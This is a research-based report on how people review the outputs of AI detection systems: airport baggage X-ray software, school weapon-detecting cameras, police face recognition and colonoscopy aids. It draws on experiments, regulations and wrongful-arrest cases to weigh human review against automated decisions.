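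Two kinds of software can help screeners. *Explosives detection systems* look for suspicious materials. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (2025), Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues put the hit rate of current systems that X-ray bags from two angles at 75 to 90%, and their false alarm rate at 6 to 20% of harmless bags. *Prohibited-item detection systems* are newer and use deep learning to recognise shapes such as guns and knives. Both usually draw a coloured box round the suspicious area.

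### Four ways to use an alarm

| Arrangement | What the screener looks at | When a bag goes to further search |
|---|---|---|
| Marks on every image | Every image, with boxes as hints | The screener objects |
| On-screen alarm resolution | The area in the box | The machine and the screener both object |
| Automated decision | Every image, for anything the machine missed | Either objects |
| Alarm-only viewing | Only the images the machine flags | The machine and the screener both object |

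An airport can ask screeners to search each bag's X-ray image with hints from the machine, which is judgement support, or to rule on the machine's alarms, which is output review. The two can look identical on the screen, and in practice screeners often do both. They look at every image, clear or confirm any box the machine has drawn, and can also stop a bag that has no box.

Under automated decision, a bag that triggers an alarm goes to further search whatever the screener thinks, but the officer at the search table still decides whether it can go on the plane. Under alarm-only viewing, screeners look only at the images of flagged bags, and the other bags pass unviewed. This is output review for the flagged bags and an automated decision for the others.

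### Should screeners be able to clear an explosives alarm?

Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, compared on-screen alarm resolution, automated decision and no software in two experiments with screeners at two international airports. Staff at the two airports differed in experience and in familiarity with such aids.

Experienced screeners were already good at finding complete bombs, which have a battery, a trigger, a detonator and wires as well as the explosive. The software helped them only with bare explosives, which lack those parts and often look like a harmless lump of organic material. Screeners with less than a year in the job were substantially better at finding both complete bombs and bare explosives when they used the software.

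Automated decision gave better detection than either of the other arrangements. Some of that gain follows from the design, because a screener who can clear alarms can dismiss bombs that the machine has already found. The more useful finding is that the false-alarm rate was slightly higher, at a level the researchers thought an airport could manage.

Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, then asked why screeners clear correct alarms. They gave 122 airport screeners a simulated task with one of three explosives detectors. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021) reports the details:

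| Simulated detector | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms correct | Share of alarms screeners acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of current machines | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Set to give fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Switched on for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

The share of alarms that screeners acted on was about the same as the share that were correct. A screener who acted on 28% of the first detector's alarms could in principle have picked almost all the correct ones. Screeners did better than picking at random, but they ignored about half of that detector's correct alarms on bare explosives. Psychologists use the term *cry-wolf effect* for people ceasing to respond to true alarms after many false ones.

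The screeners found 79 to 88% of complete bombs whichever detector they had, far more than the two weaker detectors found alone. They also cleared most of the first detector's false alarms, so all three groups stopped about the same number of harmless bags.

Huegli and colleagues recommend that when fewer than half of a detector's alarms are correct, airports should tell screeners to send every alarmed bag to further search. Almost every airport probably meets that condition. About 1 to 2% of the images a screener sees contain explosives, nearly all of them fakes that the airport uses for testing. At that rate, only 4 to 8% of the first detector's alarms would be correct. For more than half to be correct at the same hit rate, its false-alarm rate would have to be below about 2%. If screeners kept responding to alarms according to the share that were correct, they would ignore far more true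 alarms at work than they did in the experiment.

The obstacle is the number of searches. CASRA calls it impractical to search 20% of all bags. Simulations suggest that if the false-alarm rate were around 5%, an airport could resolve every alarm by testing for traces of explosives, without extra staff. Newer CT machines may achieve that rate.

### Laptops left in the bag

European rules let passengers leave laptops in their bags if the detector is good enough. This speeds up the queue but makes the images harder to read. *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) reports a test of the effect on 100 professional screeners. Every gun, knife and bomb was inside an electronic device. One group saw the devices in separate trays with no detector, a second saw them in trays with a detector's marks, and a third saw them inside packed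 bags with the marks. The detector marked 12 of the 16 bombs and 34 of the 336 harmless images.

When the devices were in trays, screeners dismissed 42% of the correct alarms and missed 60% of the bombs that the detector had not marked. With packed bags, they dismissed 54% and missed 82%. These rates can be used to estimate what would have happened if every alarmed bag had gone to further search, assuming that screeners would still have treated unmarked bags the same way.

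| | Devices in trays | Devices in bags |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs found, of 16, when screeners resolve alarms | 8.6 | 6.2 |
| Bombs found if every alarmed bag goes to search | 13.6 | 12.7 |
| Harmless images stopped when screeners resolve alarms | 9% | 4% |
| Harmless images stopped if every alarmed bag goes to search | 18% | 13% |

Screeners in both groups found fewer bombs than the 12 the detector alone would have found. With packed bags, not letting screeners clear alarms would have doubled the number of bombs found, but more than tripled the number of harmless bags searched.

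The researchers attribute the missed unmarked bombs to over-reliance on the detector, but this is harder to establish. No group searched packed bags without the software, so screeners might have missed some of the 82% anyway. The group with no software also did worse on bombs in trays than the group with marks.

Screeners filled in a questionnaire about how much they trusted the detector, but their answers were not significantly related to how often they followed it.

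### A mark in the wrong place

An explosives detector can put a box round a harmless lump of cheese in a bag that also holds a knife. Researchers call this a *miscue*. Huegli and colleagues (2025) tested whether miscues make screeners miss the knife. They recruited 112 screeners at one international airport and analysed the results of 99, excluding six who had not finished and seven with unusually low detection rates.

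Each screener judged 534 images, of which 64 contained bombs, 32 guns and 32 knives. For every screener, the detector correctly marked 48 of the bombs and put 32 marks in the wrong place. In one group, all 32 wrong marks were on harmless bags. In another, they were all on bags that held a gun or knife elsewhere, and in a third they were split equally between the two kinds of bag. The researchers told all the screeners beforehand that the detector could mark the wrong place.

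Miscues (marks on the wrong object) raised the share of knives that screeners missed by about eight percentage points. The effect on guns, which are larger and vary less in shape, was weaker and less consistent. Miscues did not slow screeners down or affect how many bombs they found. The researchers suggest that some screeners stopped searching once they had dealt with the marked object. Screeners recognised most of the miscues as wrong, so recognising a wrong mark evidently does not guarantee a proper search of the rest of the bag.

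At a real airport, the hit rate for knives would fall by less than eight points if miscues are as rare there as other false alarms. In the group whose wrong marks were all miscues, half of the bags with knives had one. If the whole effect came from those bags, a miscue made a screener about 16 points more likely to miss the knife. But a detector with a 7% false-alarm rate would produce miscues in only about 7% of bags with knives, which would lower the hit rate by about one point. The drop could be larger if cluttered bags trigger more false alarms and hide knives better. Huegli and colleagues also expect miscues to do more harm when real targets are rare.

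Sending every bag that triggers an alarm to further search would give officers a second chance to find a knife when the system has marked the wrong object, provided they look beyond that object. A more modest remedy is to give screeners a fixed procedure for resolving alarms. Hättenschwiler, Merks and Schwaninger (2018) concluded in *Airport security X-ray screening of hold baggage* that 3D images could improve detection.

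### How far screeners fall short of ideal use

All these results compare a screener who has software with the software alone, or with a screener who has none. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley used a stricter standard and compared people with a statistically ideal user. In their experiments, people used a 93% reliable aid about as well as someone who adopted its verdict half the time.

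Such a user treats the aid's verdict as one more piece of evidence. At the imaginary airport, the machine flags 90% of weapons and 10% of harmless bags, so an alarm makes a weapon nine times as likely, in terms of odds, and silence makes it nine times less likely. The ideal officer needs less evidence to stop a flagged bag and more to stop an unflagged one. If the officer could combine the full strength of the machine's evidence with their own, and the two were independent, the best possible sensitivity would be

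d′ = √(d′₁² + d′₂²)

With a sensitivity of 2.56 for the machine and 2.49 for the officer, the theoretical ceiling for the two combined is about 3.57, compared with 2.48 for an officer who adopts the machine's verdict half the time. The real ceiling is somewhat lower because the machine reports only "threat" or "clear", not how strong its evidence was.

Across three experiments, the researchers varied when the aid's verdict appeared relative to the image, how certain people were about what to look for, and how common the knives were. Performance was similar each time. The timing of the verdict is relevant to whether a person should judge before seeing the AI's answer, and it seems to have made little difference.

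### Graded alarms in a subway

Screening software could give more information than a bare verdict by showing how sure it is. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested this with a simulated subway checkpoint where 30% of the bags held a gun, a knife or another forbidden item. One version of the software labelled each image "Danger" or "Safe". Another added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for images it was less sure about. Each participant worked with a system that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time.

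With the simple labels, people did better than the system alone at every level of reliability, but their advantage in d′ shrank from about 70% with the least reliable system to 11% with the most reliable. Zhou estimates that most participants had an unaided d′ of around 2, so they had less to add to a system that scored 2.56.

With graded labels, by contrast, people using the 90% system scored only 1.87, well below the system itself. They would have matched it if they had treated "Danger" and "Warning" as alarms and the other two labels as clear. Only about 16 of every 100 images carried one of the uncertain labels, so the extra labels lowered scores by a surprising amount. Zhou suggests that these labels caused stress and confusion when following the system would have been enough.

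This is weak evidence for a design rule. The participants were graduate students, six at each level of reliability. Zhou also excluded one person for scoring below the system, an outcome the study was meant to detect. The difference between the two kinds of label at 90% was statistically significant, but the finding needs to be replicated with working screeners.

A third version hid the images that the system judged safe. This is alarm-only viewing, though Zhou calls it "automated decision". Zhou left it out of the accuracy comparison and reported only how participants felt about it. Participants with the 70% system found it unacceptable, since it would hide nine of every 30 forbidden items. Participants with the 90% system gave it their highest ratings, although it would hide three of every 30.

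### Covert tests and fake threats

Doctorow argues that airport screeners get good at spotting water bottles, which they see all day, but miss guns and bombs because these almost never turn up. The best-known test results seem to support him. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover Department of Homeland Security testers had got mock explosives or banned weapons through US checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts.

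But those *covert tests*, in which testers try to carry prohibited items past screeners who don't know they are being tested, covered the whole checkpoint. In one, a tester set off an alarm, and the officer who patted him down missed a fake explosive taped to his back. The results therefore don't show how often screeners missed a weapon on the X-ray screen, or how that compares with bottles. Screeners in the 2025 experiment found at least 90% of the bombs, but about one in eight of their images contained a bomb. The prevalence effect makes Doctorow's explanation plausible, but the published figures don't show how much of the failure it accounts for.

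Airports use *threat image projection* to show screeners weapons more often. It inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener learns afterwards that it was a fake. Together with covert tests, this raises the share of images with a prohibited item to about 2 to 4%. At the imaginary airport, adding fakes to the images of 3% of the 100,000 bags would produce 3,000 fake threats alongside 20 real weapons.

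Inserting fake threats into X-ray images is the baggage version of planting errors in a reviewer's work, and it also measures performance. A screener who viewed 200 images an hour, with fakes in 2% of them, would see four fakes an hour. If they found about 80%, the airport would need roughly 250 fakes, or more than 60 hours of viewing, to estimate their hit rate to within five percentage points. Covert tests with real objects produce results much more slowly, but they also test the machine and the officer at the search table.

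If merging a weapon image into a bag image leaves visible traces, screeners can learn to spot the traces, and their scores on the inserted images will overstate how well they find real weapons. Researchers at CASRA have studied how realistic the inserted images are and whether the scores are valid. Some makers of detection software also train it on merged images, because photographing bags with real weapons is slow and expensive. CASRA's *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023) warns that a detector trained this way could learn to recognise the traces of merging instead of the weapon.

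### What European law allows

European law now treats explosives alarms differently from alarms for other prohibited items. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023) requires staff to screen a cabin bag again by another method after an explosives alarm, which is close to the automated decision that the Swiss researchers recommended. But if an airport installed a detector before July 2023 and uses it without prohibited-item software, screeners may still clear its explosives alarms on the screen when they can tell what the object is.

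A screener resolves alarms from prohibited-item software and has to be satisfied that nothing prohibited gets through. But when an airport uses an explosives detection system, the regulation requires each image to be "viewed by the screener or analysed by" prohibited-item software, so nobody has to view the image of a bag that raises no alarm.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) already let "auto clear software" analyse images in place of a screener, even on ordinary X-ray machines. The 2023 rules require a screener to view every image from those machines.

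So the law follows half of the researchers' advice. Huegli and colleagues wanted every explosives alarm to lead to a further search, and wanted screeners to keep looking at every image because detectors miss some bombs that people can find. In their 2025 experiment, the detector marked 75% of the bombs and screeners found at least 90%, so screeners must have found at least three-fifths of the unmarked ones. Under alarm-only viewing, nobody would see the bags containing unmarked bombs unless the prohibited-item software flagged them. This would lose fewer detections for bombs hidden in laptops, because screeners missed most of those when the detector didn't mark them.

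### The first approved systems

The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an organisation of European states, runs the laboratory tests for security equipment. Its list of prohibited-item detection systems that meet a European standard had two entries on 28 July 2026 (ECAC, 2026). One is SeeTrue's software for Analogic and Rapiscan CT scanners, and the other is Smiths Detection's system for its own CT scanner. For comparison, ECAC's list of explosives detectors for cabin baggage (2026) is 32 pages long.

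Both systems meet Standard 1, the only one of the three EU standards that appears on the list. The public regulation states only that the software must detect prohibited items and raise an alarm. The detailed requirements are in a separate Commission decision, so neither the regulation nor the list specifies which items Standard 1 covers or what share of them the software must find.

An entry covers one exact configuration, down to the version of the algorithm and the part numbers of the trays. This protects against untested changes, but a maker who improves the software has to go back to ECAC. Makers told CASRA in 2023 that they don't let their systems learn while in use. Such learning would complicate certification, and it could teach a system never to raise an alarm, since almost every bag is harmless.

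The Smiths entry on ECAC's list records a test result, and the list does not mention alarm-only viewing. ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment* states that an evaluation is not an approval or a certification. National authorities approve equipment, although passing ECAC's tests makes new equipment automatically eligible for the "EU Stamp" it needs. The 2023 regulation allows unflagged bags to go unviewed. However, the trade article *Smiths Detection's automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification* (Bielby, 2026) reported that the system was approved for alarm-only workflows, and Smiths Detection (2026) announced that certification "clears the way" for them.

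### Makers' claims and missing data

CASRA surveyed ten makers of prohibited-item software in 2023. Those who gave figures claimed detection rates above 80%, and often above 90%, for almost every type of item, with false alarms on less than 10% of bags. Each maker used its own test items, so the figures can't be compared. Only three of the ten published false-alarm rates. Smiths described its detection rate as high and "at least comparable to human operators", but gave no number.

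The makers said their systems can confuse e-cigarettes with folded knives, heavy zips with ammunition, and the screws of a wheeled suitcase with cigarette lighters. They also said a bullet that points straight at the scanner is very hard to detect. Extra views help because an object that is edge-on or hidden in one view may be clear in another.

The EU Global Threats programme's *AI-powered Weapons Detection in X-ray and CT Scanning Systems* (February 2026) found that outsiders still had difficulty verifying such claims. According to the assessment, the main obstacle to better software is a shortage of training images, especially of objects that rarely appear in baggage. Police and customs officers are finding relatively more gun parts and fewer complete guns. Traffickers may split the parts between several bags, and 3D-printed parts can have unfamiliar shapes and densities. The assessment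 recommends a shared European library of images for training and testing, and certification standards that are updated as smuggling methods change.

The shortage matters most under alarm-only viewing, because a screener never sees an odd plastic part that the software has not learned to recognise.

### Would alarm-only viewing find more weapons?

Smiths Detection lists increased security, lower costs and faster queues as benefits of alarm-only viewing. The lower costs and faster queues are easy to believe, because the officer at the imaginary airport would view about a tenth as many images and stop about a tenth as many harmless bags.

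The security claim is less certain. If hit rates don't change, this is the "both must object" rule, which finds 14.4 of the 20 weapons, compared with 16 when the officer works alone. To break even, the officer would have to find 89% of the weapons in flagged bags instead of 80%. That might be possible, because about one flagged bag in 560 would hold a weapon, compared with one in 5,000 of all bags, and people find more targets when targets are more common. The officer could also spend longer on each image. If better software caught 95% of weapons, the officer would have to find only 84% of those in flagged bags to break even.

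None of the experiments with professional screeners tested this. Threat image projection could measure how well screeners do with flagged bags, but it can't measure what the software lets through if the fake threats are added to the image after the software has analysed it. To measure that, an airport would need covert testers to carry real prohibited items through both kinds of lane, including items that the software's makers had not chosen.

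## Weapon-detecting cameras and face recognition

A false alarm from baggage software usually leads to a search, but one from a school's security camera can bring armed police, and a false match from face-recognition software can get someone jailed. Both technologies usually rely on output review, in which a person is supposed to confirm the software's alert or proposed match before anyone acts.

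### A snack bag in Baltimore County

Weapon-detecting software runs on a school's existing cameras and looks for objects that resemble guns. Schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use software from Omnilert. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) explains that after an alert, the district's safety staff should look at the image, validate or cancel the alert, and call the police only if they validate it. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only for information.

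On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating a bag of Doritos outside Kenwood High School after football practice. Omnilert's software sent an alert at 7:04 p.m. A company spokesman told The Baltimore Banner that Omnilert's monitoring team checked the image and forwarded it to the district. By 7:06, two of the district's safety managers and a school safety official from the police department had reviewed the alert and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. Police arrived at 7:23, pointed guns at Allen and handcuffed him. They searched him and found the empty bag.

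The first review failed when Omnilert's team forwarded a false alert. The spokesman said the image still looks like a gun to most people. Officers at the scene thought it looked more like a bag, according to WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*.

The district's reviewers reached the right answer within two minutes, but the principal missed the cancellation and still acted on the alert. She had opened it from a text message and enlarged the video on her phone. The state's inspector general for education found that zooming in could make a user overlook the cancellation message, The Baltimore Banner reported. Fifteen people had received the alert, and any of them could call the police without going through the safety staff.

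The district responded by retraining its administrators, but this relies on a principal remembering the procedure while looking at what seems to be a gun. Charles County, also in Maryland, has the simpler safeguard of sending alerts only to its security team. Its safety director said the county had had no false positives. Baltimore County could also hold back the principal's alert until the review ends, though a principal facing a real gunman would lose a minute or two.

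Human review seems to stop most alerts. Baltimore County's system has sent thousands of alerts since 2023, and the inspector general found that fewer than 1% required a call to the police. This avoided many armed responses, but the figure doesn't show whether reviewers ever cancelled an alert about a real gun.

### A clarinet in Florida

On 9 December 2025, ZeroEyes software flagged a suspected gunman at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. Human reviewers confirmed the threat and alerted the police, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2025), and the school went into lockdown. The suspect was a student in camouflage clothing carrying a clarinet. He had been holding it against his shoulder like a rifle, according to the police report described in WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025).

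Zalaznick's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* describes how an officer searched classrooms and found nobody, after which dispatchers looked at the image more closely and told him that the rifle might be a band instrument. The review failed at the confirmation step, and no one else questioned the image until after police had reached the school.

The dispatchers' doubts came from the image that had been flagged to police, so a more careful first look might have prevented the lockdown. But the reviewers may have had good reason to pass it on. If dismissing a real gunman is 1,000 times as bad as locking down a school for nothing, a reviewer should raise the alarm whenever the chance of a real gun is above about 0.1%, and nearly all of those alarms will be false. This makes it important what the police are told. An officer who has seen the picture and knows that the reviewer is unsure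 can approach a child differently from one who has heard only that there is a gunman.

### Why candidate lists contain look-alikes

Police use face recognition in two main ways. In an investigation, they search a database of known faces using a picture of an unknown person, often from a security camera. The software returns a *candidate list* of the most similar faces, and a reviewer decides whether any of them is the same person. A detective may then investigate that person, show their photograph to a witness and seek an arrest. In live face recognition, software compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist and alerts nearby officers to possible matches.

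A face recognition search can produce a full candidate list even when the right person isn't in the database. Italy's police system, SARI, searches more than ten million images and always returns 50 candidates but never declares a match, according to *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (Naser, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026).

A bigger database makes the reviewer's job harder. Suppose one person in 100,000 looks enough like the suspect to fool a reviewer. Ten people chosen at random would almost certainly not include such a lookalike, but a database of a million people would contain about ten, and good software would put them at the top of the list.

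*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) measured how well people use these lists. The study used real Australian passport photographs and software that the passport office ran to detect people applying under a second name. Each list showed eight faces, and half of the lists included an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick the applicant or say that none of the faces matched.

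| Participants | Number | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who review these lists at work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Answering "not in the list" every time would have scored 50% but caught no fraud. The review staff did no better than untrained people, and staff with more years in the job were no more accurate. Passport officers also did poorly at checking people in person. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) found that officers accepted 14% of "fraudulent" photographs when they compared them with the person presenting them.

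The examiners' advantage is large, though only seven were tested. They missed about as many true matches as everyone else but were much less likely to pick the wrong face, which is the error that could lead police to an innocent person. The study can't show whether they learned this skill or already had it. Passport staff ranged from 20% to 85% correct, so an agency could improve its accuracy a lot by testing its staff and giving the work to the best of them.

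The task may be even harder in real work, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. One estimate is that about one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. The review staff checked an average of 60 lists a day, so each of them would see a fraudulent application about once every seven working days.

Naser and colleagues tested 180 untrained people on lists of 50 faces like SARI's. When the target was absent, participants wrongly identified someone in 28% of lists if they saw the faces in a grid, and in about 40% if they saw them four at a time or one by one. Participants studied the target's face for only five seconds beforehand, although they could display it again beside any candidate. Police operators usually have more time.

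### What a stated match does to the reviewer

Some systems show the reviewer a verdict or a similarity score as well as the faces. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) tested how a verdict affects people's judgement. They asked 376 volunteers whether 12 pairs of photographs showed the same person, and analysed the answers of 343. Some volunteers saw a label on each pair, presented as the verdict of a computer or another person. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw the label "same" and the rest saw "different", so the labels carried no information.

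| Label | Said "same" when it was one person | Said "same" when it was two people | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 |

Volunteers were about 50% more likely to accept a false match when the faces were labelled "same" than when they were labelled "different". The differences in d′, a measure of how well people tell matches from non-matches, could be due to chance. The labels therefore seem to have changed how much resemblance people required to accept a match, without making them worse at telling faces apart. A label from a computer had the same effect as one from a person.

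Knowing the software's conclusion makes a reviewer's agreement less informative than it looks. When reviewers saw no label, they were 3.7 times as likely to answer "same" for a true match as for a false one (70% against 19%). After seeing a "same" label, they were only 2.9 times as likely to do so. The AI Act will require a second reviewer for some biometric matches, but this would not remove the problem if both reviewers know what the software concluded.

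In a newer experiment, *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people judged pairs of faces before seeing the answer of a system that was right 92.3% of the time. They got 65.3% right by themselves and 78.9% after seeing the system's answer. For their final score to be that far below the system's, they must have rejected at least 14% of its correct answers. They also changed a correct answer to agree with the system in 138 of the 774 judgements it got wrong. They could not look at the faces again before their final answer, which may have made them more willing to defer to the system.

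Some people do better than the software. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, tested 94 people with a system that was about 93% accurate. Forty scored higher than the system when they saw its predictions without being told how accurate it was, and 30 did so without help. Each score came from only 48 pairs, so some of these people were probably lucky.

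Details about candidates' pasts may be more dangerous than confidence scores. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025), 149 members of the public compared a picture of a criminal with three candidates, none of whom was the right person. Each candidate was randomly assigned a confidence score in one task and a detail about their past in the other.

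Most people picked someone, 74% in the first task and 57% in the second. A high score made a face seem more similar but did not make people more likely to choose it. They were more likely to choose a candidate who had supposedly committed similar crimes. Among those who picked someone in the second task, 51% chose that candidate, compared with 23% for the one who had served in the Coast Guard. The first task showed only White men and the second only Black men, so the difference between the tasks may have had more than one cause.

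Stewart and Kukucka suggest hiding scores and personal details until the reviewer has recorded a decision. They also suggest adding people to the list of look-alikes who could not have committed the crime, such as someone who had already died. This is another form of planted error. If half the look-alikes on each list were known to be innocent, and reviewers picked one of them in 10% of searches, they would probably pick other innocent people about as often.

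Another option is to have the human and the software decide independently, then combine their decisions. Hua and colleagues cite research in which a statistical combination did better than either alone.

### Arrests that began with a "lead"

American police policies often call a face-recognition result an *investigative lead*, meaning that it can suggest whom to investigate but does not justify an arrest. How well this safeguard works depends on how detectives follow up the lead.

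In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family for stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched a frame of the shop's security video to an old driving licence photograph of him. The report to detectives stated that the match was only a lead, not grounds for arrest. Detectives then put his photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who picked him even though she had seen only the video and not the theft itself. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

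The line-up mostly repeated the evidence from the face-recognition match. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so anyone comparing the line-up with that video was likely to choose him too. Even someone who saw the crime can make this mistake, because the software has found a person who looks like the one they saw. In 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a face-recognition match and an identification by the victim. She was eight months pregnant, and nobody had described the carjacker as pregnant.

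By January 2025, The Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after face-recognition matches. It found that police could probably have ruled out most of these people by ordinary means, such as checking alibis. An error rate can't be calculated from this count, because nobody knows how many correct arrests also followed face-recognition matches or how many wrongful ones were never discovered.

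Training is also scarce. Stewart and Kukucka cite a US government report which found that only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it.

Detroit changed its rules in 2024 to settle Williams's lawsuit. Police there may no longer arrest someone based only on a match, or on a match followed by a line-up. Before they can hold a line-up, they need independent evidence that links the person to the crime. Evidence such as a phone record or a fingerprint can contradict the software because it doesn't depend on the person's face, as a line-up does. Maryland passed a law the same year that bars police from arresting someone based only on a match. These rules address the fault in the Williams case more directly than the word "lead" did, because they specify what must happen before an arrest.

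### Live face recognition in London

Officers using live face recognition have little time to look for other evidence, because the person is walking past. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the Metropolitan Police's early trials in London and published their findings in the 2019 *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*.

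Of the 42 face recognition matches analysed, officers judged 16 not credible and decided to act on the other 26. Four of those 26 people disappeared into the crowd. Officers stopped the other 22 and checked their identities, and only eight had been correctly matched to the watchlist.

Review helped. If all 16 rejected matches were wrong, the officers caught 16 of 30 known false matches. Leaving out the four people who got away, the share of correct matches rose from 21% before review to 36% among the people stopped. But 14 people had to prove who they were because a reviewer had accepted a false match. Fussey and Murray saw a presumption in favour of intervening, and some officers moved to stop people before the review had finished.

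The software has improved much since. By the Metropolitan Police's own figures, only ten of more than 2,000 alerts were false in the year to September 2025. Many people are spared a needless stop as a result, but officers now see about 200 correct alerts for every false one. An officer who had never seen a false alert could easily come to treat the next alert as proof of identity.

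## What each arrangement does to skill and responsibility

London officers who use live face recognition now get almost no practice at spotting false alerts, because there are so few. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the same problem in industrial plants, where operators watched automatic controls that rarely failed.

### The hardest task and the least practice

Engineers automate a plant partly because they think its operators are unreliable. But they leave the operators the tasks that the engineers could not automate, which often include taking over when something goes wrong.

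Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new temperature in a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. Bainbridge warned that an experienced operator who has only watched for years may have become a beginner again. The operator also takes over when something has already gone wrong, so if the temperature swings, they can't easily tell whether the original fault or their own clumsy correction caused it.

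Knowledge fades too, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice because people learn how a process behaves by controlling it. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations would lack this experience. A hospital whose radiologists had all trained with AI from their first year might have the same problem.

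Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator. The most reliable plants may need to spend the most on training, because their operators get the least practice in ordinary work. She advised against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, since they would stop trusting it. Deliberately adding errors to an AI's output might have the same drawback, though perhaps less if reviewers know that some errors are deliberate.

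### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken experts' unaided performance comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced detection software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The software marks possible polyps on the screen, and the doctor decides what to do about them.

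The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from roughly the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors had almost 28 years' experience on average. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the difference.

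When the software was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is better than the 22.4% they managed with it off but no better than before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may therefore have overstated the benefit of AI. If doctors in a trial use AI with some patients and not others, the software may look good partly because their unaided work has got worse.

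A before-and-after comparison can't separate the software's effect from that of everything else that changed that winter. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose by 74%, from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the study has no record of how long they spent looking.

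The later patients also included more men and were more likely to have had sedation. In the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025), a Stanford gastroenterologist, thinks that other differences between the patients probably remained after the adjustment. Data from similar clinics that had not introduced AI would have helped show whether detection fell there too. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, hardly changed.

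Even if the software caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. People with decades of practice are unlikely to forget in three months how to recognise a polyp. They may instead have got used to waiting for the marker and searched less actively on days without it. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they had AI.

### A Norwegian trial that took the AI away

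In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested whether any effect lasts. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

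| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept some of their improvement, but this effect disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctors did the examinations. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The inexperienced doctors were also still learning the job, and an average of 17 months passed between the first and last phases, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss of skill.

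The results don't rule out a lasting drop of up to about five percentage points for the experienced doctors. Pedersen and colleagues think the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegian doctors paid little attention to the software, which did not help them find more polyps, and so did not come to depend on its markers.

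Some loss of unaided skill may be worth accepting if the AI helps enough. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. If a clinic's detection rate rose by eight percentage points with the AI and fell by six without it, the clinic would find adenomas in more patients overall as long as it used the AI for more than 43% of them. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the trials overstated the benefit, which would make the break-even point higher.

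### Whether judgement support preserves skill better

Autor and Manyika expect experts to stay in practice if they keep doing the work and AI only helps. Both colonoscopy studies tested that arrangement, because the doctor still steered the camera and made every decision. The Polish result is therefore a warning about AI support for human judgement rather than human review of AI outputs.

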